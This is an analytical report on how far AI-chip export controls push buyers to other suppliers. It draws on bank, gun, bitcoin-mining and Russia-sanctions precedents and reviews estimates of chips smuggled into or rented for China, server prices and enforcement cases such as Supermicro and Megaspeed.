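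The branches replaced only a third of the lost lending, perhaps partly because they were small. Their combined lending was about 11% of the regulated banks', so they would have had to expand by 9% to replace all of a 1% cut by those banks. Huawei would have to expand even more, by almost 16%, to replace a 1% cut in everyone else's chips, because its own chips made up roughly 6% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. This limit doesn't apply to a company that rents Nvidia chips abroad, because it doesn't need another chipmaker to produce more.

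A displacement rate of a third would not by itself be a reason to reject a chip licence. By the break-even formula, the licence would still be worthwhile unless the harm from losing track of a unit of computing power were more than twice the benefit of denying one.

In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found a stronger effect inside banking groups that owned both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch. These groups seemed to move loans from the subsidiary to the branch. A cloud company with data centres in several countries could similarly keep a customer's business by moving it to a country with less monitoring.

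Bank regulators have since tried to close this gap by cooperating. Under the international Basel III standards, when one country raises a particular capital buffer for loans to its economy, other countries are meant to apply the higher buffer to their own banks' loans there. A chip rule could work the same way if the countries that host large data centres adopted the same threshold and the same duty to identify customers.

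### Handguns in Virginia

Gun laws differ between American states, and guns are easy to carry from one to another. In July 1993 Virginia limited each buyer to one handgun a month. Traffickers who supplied other states had the most to lose from this cap.

Weil and Knox, in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (1996), measured the effect using police traces. When police recover a gun in a criminal investigation, they can ask the federal firearms bureau to trace where and when it was bought. Weil and Knox used the bureau's records of 14,606 guns to calculate what share of those bought in the southeastern states came from Virginia.

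| Where police recovered the guns | Virginia's share, bought before the limit | Virginia's share, bought after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 27% of 11,876 | 19% of 2,730 |
| New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Massachusetts | 34.8% of 3,169 | 15.5% of 919 |

Virginia's share of the southeastern guns that reached the five northeastern states fell by more than half. But this doesn't show how many traffickers stopped and how many switched to another state. Suppose 1,000 of these guns reached the northeast before the limit, 348 from Virginia and 652 from its neighbours.

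If no buyers switched to another state, the neighbours still supplied 652 guns. Virginia would then have supplied about 120 to have a 15.5% share, so the total would have fallen from 1,000 to about 770. If everyone who stopped buying in Virginia switched to another state, the total stayed at 1,000, with 155 guns from Virginia and 845 from its neighbours. Both cases match Weil and Knox's figures, but the displacement rate is zero in the first and 100% in the second.

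Weil and Knox concluded that the limit was an effective way to disrupt illegal gun transfers between states. That seems right for Virginia's role as a source, but their figures don't show that criminals in New York had fewer guns.

Weil worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a gun-control group. An official of the National Rifle Association, which had lobbied against the law, called the study "bogus", according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995). More specific concerns are that police don't trace every gun they find, and that guns bought after the limit took effect had less time to turn up in an investigation.

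*State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2013) used gun traces from across the United States and found that crime guns tend to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. This suggests that strict laws do send some buyers elsewhere, although states with strict laws may also differ from the others in ways that affect the flow of guns. The flows were larger between nearby states, so distance gave strict states some protection. Distance would protect a country less against smuggled AI chips, which are worth so much that shipping adds little to their cost.

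The other study, *Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, 2013), examines the end of a control. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, but California kept its own. Dube found that homicides and seizures of crime guns then rose more in Mexican districts closer to Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, where the weapons were legal again. If buyers in Mexico had already been replacing every gun the US ban kept from them, its end should have made little difference. The displacement rate under the ban was therefore probably below 100%.

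None of these laws is much like a duty to report large chip purchases. The closest match is a federal requirement that gun dealers report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. This requirement already applied nationwide before Virginia introduced its limit, so there was no state without it to compare against. It evidently hadn't stopped traffickers from buying in Virginia, but it may have deterred some.

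In 2011 the firearms bureau extended the duty to certain rifles, but only in the four states that border Mexico. Researchers could compare rifle sales in those states with sales in neighboring states such as Oklahoma or Nevada. There appears to be no published estimate of how many buyers moved. Such an estimate would be better evidence about a chip reporting rule than any of the studies above.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

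Bitcoin miners run machines whose chips repeat one kind of calculation, each time guessing at a valid answer. The network pays new coins to whoever finds one first, so a miner's income depends on its share of all the guesses made worldwide. The chips are useless for AI, but like AI chips they are specialised, need a great deal of electricity, and can be shipped abroad.

Mining also has a public measure of its total computing power, which AI computing lacks. Anyone can estimate the speed of the whole network, called the hashrate, from how quickly valid answers appear, without knowing who owns the machines. Hashrate is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

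China had once hosted three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining. In June 2021 its government banned mining, and the global hashrate fell by 38% that month. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the drop roughly equalled China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off nearly all at once. The hashrate then rose by 20% over July and August. If that is 20% of the lower level, the network had made up about a third of the loss within two months.

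The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the network's low point at 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December the network had reached 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

| Country | Share before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 38% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
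| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The first three columns come from Cambridge. The last comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different method, so small differences between it and the earlier columns mean little.

The displacement rate over the six months to December 2021 was probably somewhat lower than the nearly 100% calculated from the totals alone, because mining was already growing outside China and part of the global recovery would have happened without the ban. American miners added 10.4 EH/s between January and June 2021, about 2 EH/s a month. In the next two months they added 16.6 EH/s, about 12 EH/s more than they would have added at the earlier pace.

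The location data are also doubtful. They come from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and record where each one appears to connect from. A miner can hide its location by connecting through another country. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together appeared to host 9% of the world's mining, but Rauchs found little or no evidence of growing activity there.

China's figures show no mining in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Finding buildings and power for that many machines in a month seems nearly impossible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had continued secretly in China while appearing to be abroad, then stopped hiding their location. If so, the August figures for countries besides Germany and Ireland were probably too high as well, because those two could account for only about a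 third of the 30 EH/s.

These doubts affect the figures for each country much more than the total. The fall in the global hashrate shows that most Chinese machines stopped for a time, regardless of their reported locations. Without a similar total for AI chips, a government that saw registered chips disappear from one country and others appear elsewhere would have much more trouble telling whether chips had moved or had been registered at a false address.

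Mining in China continues five years after the ban. Philpot estimates it at about 115 EH/s, the third-largest amount in the world. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) had put it at about 145 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025. Both estimates come from Luxor, a mining company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) reports that Luxor combines pool data with hardware sales and the use of its machines' software. The ban has clearly reduced China's share, though that share had already halved between 2019 and the ban.

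Moving abroad didn't always free miners from regulation for long. Kazakhstan was one of the most popular destinations in 2021, but it soon ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. By 2026 it hosted less than 2% of the world's mining. Malaysia plans a disclosure law and may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

A control can also send an activity somewhere worse. Cambridge cites research which found that China's ban increased the environmental damage from bitcoin mining.

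Bitcoin mining is probably close to an upper limit for how fast specialised hardware can move. A mining machine works alone and needs little more than electricity and an ordinary internet connection, whereas a training cluster needs fast links between thousands of chips. The Bitcoin network also issues new coins at a roughly fixed rate, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more and had more reason to expand. But a company that rents AI chips only has to find a data centre abroad with chips to spare, which could be quicker than shipping a mining machine.

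### Electronics and other goods for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and its allies banned many exports to Russia, including electronics. Much of the world didn't join them. Of the four cases, this case is the closest to US chip controls, because the bans target one country's buyers and the goods can pass through neighbours without such bans.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, examined monthly exports across 5,369 product lines from January 2017 to December 2022. Direct EU exports to Russia fell sharply after the sanctions of March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose. They interpret this as a sign that some goods reached Russia through those countries.

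Descriptions of how much reached Russia this way differ widely. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* calls the flows massive and argues that the boom is far too large to reflect demand in the Caucasus and Central Asia, though it describes its evidence as circumstantial. But the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), where Chupilkin and Plekhanov work, described evasion through these countries as limited in scale. Usov summarises the findings for the bank in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*.

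Both descriptions can be right. Suppose exports to a small neighbour rise tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million, while direct exports to Russia fall from $5 billion to $2 billion. The neighbour now imports far more than its own people could use. But even if all the extra goods went on to Russia, the displacement rate would be only 3%. Likewise, when chip imports multiply in a small country, we can't conclude that a control has failed without knowing how much they fell elsewhere.

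Trade statistics often record the dollar value of goods rather than their number, so they can overstate displacement if sellers charge more when the direct route is closed. If Russia used to buy 1,000 components directly at $100 each and now buys $80,000 worth indirectly, displacement looks like 80%. But if the price has doubled, Russia is getting only 400 components, and the true rate is 40%. European export records also omit any markup a reseller adds after the goods leave Europe. Even if a sanction doesn't stop the goods, it can raise their price, so that the same budget buys fewer of them.

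A later version of the study adds a second sign of evasion. Chupilkin and colleagues compared what exporting countries recorded as sent to Russia's neighbours with what those neighbours recorded as received. Some goods that were due to travel through Russia never arrived. Supporters of a chip registry propose the same comparison between sellers' and buyers' records, and it seems to work on a large scale. It can't identify the companies responsible by itself, and some of the mismatch may come from delays and clerical errors.

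The first study's data stop about ten months after the main sanctions began, before traders had much time to adapt. The data also can't show how much Russia replaced European goods with goods from other makers, such as those in China. The total displacement rate, across every route and supplier, could be much higher than the trade through the three neighbours suggests.

### Strength of control and displacement

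The table arranges the cases from the weakest control to the strongest.

| Control | Strength | Displacement found | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reports of multiple handgun sales | Report after the sale | Not measured | No state without the duty to compare with |
| UK capital requirements for banks | Extra cost for the seller | About 33% | Leaves out foreign lenders and bonds |
| Virginia's limit of one handgun a month | Cap on each buyer | Anything from none to all | Measures Virginia's share, not the total |
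| US assault weapons ban, until 2004 | Ban on sales | Probably below 100% | Inferred from what followed the ban's end |
| Sanctions on exports to Russia | Ban on selling listed goods to one country | Some, which the EBRD called limited | Covers only 2022 and a few routes |
| China's ban on bitcoin mining | Ban on the activity | Close to 100% within six months | Mining was already growing elsewhere |

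The strongest control produced the most displacement, but displacement did not rise steadily with the strength of the control. This is partly because the last two rows measure different things. The mining figure includes replacement by anyone anywhere, while the Russian evidence covers only a few routes. If researchers had counted only Chinese machines that reappeared in Kazakhstan, the mining ban would also seem to have caused much less displacement.

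The alternatives also differed in how easily they could expand. Miners outside China were already in business and could add machines as soon as they had power for them. Foreign banks' branches in Britain were legal and well known to borrowers, but too small to replace most of the lost lending without growing very fast. For chips, this suggests checking how much spare capacity unmonitored suppliers have before using the severity of the rule to estimate how much buying would shift to them.

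Nobody has measured displacement for a reporting duty, the weakest control. The rate could be higher than the banks' 33%, but that would hardly matter if the duty deterred only a few buyers.

### When nearby places benefit too

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer than AI researchers have. If the police install cameras in one car park, thieves may move to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place or situation, such as better locks and lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or type of offence. Displacement appeared in 26% of those observations.

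In 27%, crime also fell in places where nobody had done anything to prevent it, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the cameras are, so they avoid the neighbouring car parks as well.

The 26% is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, however little, not the share of crime that was displaced. Guerette and Bowers could compare increases in crime elsewhere with reductions in the target area in only 13 studies. Where crime did move in those studies, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

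Bowers and colleagues (2011) reviewed 44 studies of policing focused on small areas. On average, crime in the surrounding areas didn't change significantly, and if anything it fell slightly. However, evaluators mostly measure crime near the targeted area, so they would miss an offender who moved across the city.

An unusually large experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city, which randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive more police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, while violent crime did not. Someone who steals for money can steal on the next street, but many assaults arise from a particular quarrel. Buying chips is much more like stealing for money, so the average result for all crime probably understates how readily chip buyers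 would move to less monitored suppliers.

Diffusion of benefits could still occur for chips, though probably through sellers more than buyers. A chip maker that has built a system to check customers under one government's rule may find it simpler to check everyone, or may want to head off stricter rules elsewhere. Nvidia imposed location checks on foreign neoclouds eleven days after BIS's November rule took effect, though the rule didn't require such checks. Nvidia may have had other reasons, such as the Megaspeed investigation and the bills before Congress.

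Buyers are less likely to stay away from suppliers that a rule doesn't cover, because they don't have to guess which places are under watch, as a thief does. BIS publishes its threshold and the list of countries where the strictest requirements apply. Companies need this information to comply, but those that want to avoid the rule can also use it to see where the rule ends.

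## How many AI chips have reached buyers barred from having them

Since October 2022, some Chinese companies have obtained AI chips that American export controls bar them from having. Nobody can count these chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

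Less than half of the 660,000 comes from cases that journalists or prosecutors have described. The rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI made a diversion estimate, based on chips that left legitimate supply chains, and a resale estimate, based on chips for sale in China. Smuggled chips have to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

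The diversion estimate starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
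| Chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | just under 30,000 | about 30,000 |

Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to a front company and that most of them ended up in China. They say $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025 but give no figure for other months. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips did. It then cuts the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reports.

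In the last and most important step, Epoch AI divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. Its central guess for that share is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, although a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%.

The total depends on this guess. By a rough calculation, it would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents if three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. Subtracting a fifth to allow for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000.

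smuggled total = detected amount ÷ share detected = 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's diversion estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly all of that range, since the total would be about 190,000 at a rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

A detection rate of 25% implies that for every chip in a known case, smugglers moved three more that nobody noticed. This is easy to believe of small traders but harder to believe of operations as large as the one alleged at Supermicro, because several others of that size would have to remain undiscovered. However, the same reasoning would have been badly wrong before the Supermicro case became public.

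### Counting the sellers

Selling these chips is legal in China, so traders can advertise them, which lets journalists count the traders. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells.

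For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors like these, so the total smuggled would be about 146,000.

Sales per vendor are the weakest part of this calculation because the highest value is almost 60 times the lowest. Vendors who talk to reporters may also exaggerate their sales. Epoch AI's resale estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

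Epoch AI gets its final figure by averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, and the lower end of the combined range (290,000) is higher than that of either estimate. This narrowing would be reasonable if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but they share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers may have been among those that reporters found on sale. A true total of 200,000 is therefore probably more likely than the combined range suggests.

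### Other counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated the number for 2025. Epoch AI compares both estimates with its own.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
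| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

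In July 2025, US officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). If the Supermicro allegations are true, that estimate was almost certainly too low. At the average price per chip in the Supermicro case, the $510 million of servers alleged to have arrived in April and May 2025 would have contained about 16,000 chips.

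Counts based only on documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly name, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

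Small numbers of chips matter more if the buyers are military. The business-intelligence firm Wirescreen found about 500 instances between 2019 and 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). Many involved a single server with eight chips. Some requests predate the controls, and the records don't prove that every purchase succeeded. But a government trying to keep these units from getting any advanced chips could fail even if total smuggling were far below Epoch AI's lowest figure.

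A government that cares about China's total computing power mainly needs to know how much of the lost legal trade smuggling replaced. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies would have legally bought another 2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Smuggling would then have replaced 33% of them at Epoch AI's median estimate, and between 15% and 80% across its range. If the figure were 4 million, these percentages would halve. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought, so the share replaced is even less certain than the amount of smuggling.

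The US ban on the H20 shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of this weakened chip before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The Financial Times then reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model puts smuggling at about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban, so the later figure isn't enough to show that buyers replaced the H20 with smuggled chips. The ban may well have increased smuggling, since the newspaper could report only the sales it found, but the size of any increase can't be worked out from its report.

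### Servers from Malaysia

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. In a September 2026 analysis, summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The study of sanctions on Russia used the same kind of comparison.

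The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Someone who breaks US rules by sending chips to China has a reason to keep the shipment out of Malaysia's records. The importer has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, because China doesn't prohibit the trade.

Part of the gap could have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. But even if these added 10% to the $0.6 billion, they would explain only $60 million of the missing $3.2 billion.

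Trade through Hong Kong could explain much more of the gap. If a Malaysian company sells servers to a Hong Kong trader who sends them on to the mainland, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's customs BoP gap is not a customs problem* notes that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted comparisons of American and Chinese trade figures. This would mean that the gap includes lawful trade, though it wouldn't rule out smuggling, since some of the shipments that C4ADS identified also went to Hong Kong. Comparing Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's exports to China would help to separate lawful trade from smuggling.

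The two countries may also classify the same equipment differently. A server may contain no AI chips, or only chips that were legal to sell to China at the time, such as the H20 before April 2025.

If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The 180,000 can't be added to that estimate, which already covers every route into China. The gap makes it more plausible that smuggling is worth billions of dollars, but it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 660,000 H100-equivalents.

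Malaysia had enough equipment for trade on this scale. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Much of this presumably went into Malaysia's own new data centres.

Malaysian officials have intercepted very little of it. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026. That is about 0.4% of the trade gap. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani, who is preparing a disclosure law for data centres, has acknowledged that some companies shipped chips abroad. But on 18 November he said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that data centre tenants had shipped chips abroad in breach of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia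 says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He wanted to see the shipping documents before accusing anyone.

### What a B300 server costs in China

Prices are available much sooner than estimates of quantity. The table tracks the price of a server with eight B300 chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell freely to China.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a multiple |
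|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($570,000) | about $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | about $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3 to 4 |
| Late November 2026 | about 20 million yuan ($3 million), and up to $3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5 to 7 |

Industry sources gave Reuters the figures for late 2025 and April, in a report carried by The Standard. Traders in Shenzhen gave the Washington Post the later figures, according to The Insider's *WP*. The trader who gave the September price recalled it two months later. The American price in the last two rows is an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, because Nvidia doesn't publish one.

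Other reports broadly agree. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the November markup at five to six times the American price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price in its headline of $2.8 million on 9 November for a B300 "rack". This probably means the same eight-chip server, since a full rack of 72 chips would cost far more.

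These are asking prices, and some sellers may have had nothing to sell. The Post's reporters saw less powerful Nvidia products but could not confirm that any B300 servers were available, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*.

Even so, a change this large is informative. In late 2025, a Chinese company willing to buy smuggled chips paid only about $70,000 more per server because of the ban. A year later, it paid about $2.5 million more. A company with 100 million yuan could have bought 25 servers in late 2025, 14 the following April and 5 in November.

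A worldwide shortage can't explain the growing gap between server prices in China and the United States, because the American price rose by only about 10% between late 2025 and April. If smugglers could easily have brought in more servers, they would have bought them abroad for about $550,000 and undercut each other in China. The gap kept growing, which suggests that they couldn't get enough servers or wanted much more money for the risk of being caught.

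But we can't tell from a higher price whether fewer chips arrived. Suppose smugglers sold 100 servers a month at 4 million yuan each. The price might rise to 7 million because only 50 servers now arrive and demand hasn't changed. It could also rise by the same amount if 150 servers now arrive but demand has grown even more, so that buyers would have taken 300 at the old price.

Demand in China did rise sharply. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and Chinese models' share of the tokens used worldwide rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. Three leading Chinese developers reported that their token use had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December. This growth must explain part of the price increase by April, although Reuters' sources also blamed tighter enforcement.

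By November, sales may have been suffering. A trader told the Post that the price goes up whenever the American government or Nvidia restricts supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low. This is one trader's opinion. There appears to be no published estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China in 2026.

### The Supermicro case and Nvidia's buyer list

Enforcement may have had its clearest effect in the Supermicro case. In March 2026 US authorities prosecuted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and others linked to it. Reuters's sources said that B300 prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the smuggling market came under pressure, and that the chips became scarce after the prosecution.

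The prosecution may have worked mainly by frightening other sellers. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public. The loss of that supply should therefore have affected prices earlier, unless traders had enough stock to make up for it for some months.

Shutting down two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995 also made prices jump, but prices returned to normal within four months. By contrast, the price of a B300 server has roughly tripled since April. Chip smugglers can't make their own chips, which may be why supply hasn't recovered. But the United States and Nvidia also kept adding restrictions, so the later increases can't all be attributed to one prosecution.

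In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers authorised to buy its AI chips. The remaining customers were on a new list of companies that had passed tougher checks, in which Nvidia's staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed users. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown*.

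B300 prices in China doubled between April and September, which is consistent with a real reduction in supply. But the number of customers Nvidia removed is a poor measure of the size of that reduction. If most were small resellers, Nvidia could have lost half its Asian customers and hardly any sales. Some of the removed companies were presumably honest, and no published figures show how many of them found other suppliers.

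### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to find out what happened to a large number of chips. The Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia listed the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Some could have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

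US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected one of its sites with Singaporean police in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 17 November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments issued a joint statement that mentioned 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

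Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has also ordered an internal investigation, according to 444's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026).

*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, along with six other companies that an official linked to Megaspeed. One of the six was Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which had lent money to a Megaspeed company. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake and that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

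Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because the department left out a provision covering goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because other US rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so either way it probably had little effect on the supply of chips in China.

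Four days later, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia equipment was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. The equipment included a GB300 rack with 72 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. It is unclear how this one reached China. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted it. The documents cover only equipment that companies had used to secure loans, so they give little indication of how many other chips are there.

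In late November, Nvidia went further than its list of approved buyers and told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary. It should leave smugglers with fewer chips to divert, but it also stops deliveries to lawful customers in those countries.

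The new US rules may cost Nvidia very little. The news site 444 reported on 1 December that they had not changed the company's growth plans, because demand for its chips still exceeded supply.

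## Whether buyers turn to rented computing and Chinese-made chips

A Chinese company that can't legally buy the chips it wants can get computing power without smugglers. Until November 2026 it could rent Nvidia chips in another country fairly openly, and it has always been able to buy chips from Huawei or another Chinese maker. Each of these channels probably supplies more computing power than smuggling does.

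### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk's two-part study, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It starts with low and high estimates of the number of chips in each known project, the most important of which is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. It adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The final estimate is the median of many simulated draws from all these ranges.

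The multiplier is necessary but hard to check. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling on what anyone could rent, and Chinese companies don't rent all of it. King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and removes sales to China and to companies that have no cloud business, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and King lowers this to 9 million after looking more closely at the smaller buyers. The lower figure is based on reported rentals, and King thinks the actual amount is probably close to it.

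The two estimates are close enough to suggest that Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's stock. But both depend on what journalists have found, so they could easily both be too high or both be too low.

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, so ChinaTalk's estimate is equivalent to about 30 deals of this size. The Carnegie Endowment also found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, which suggests that they expect renting to be a permanent part of their supply.

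The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, so rented chips are a real substitute for purchased ones. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. This seems mistaken, because the chips in a training cluster need fast links to each other, but the engineers who start the job can be far away.

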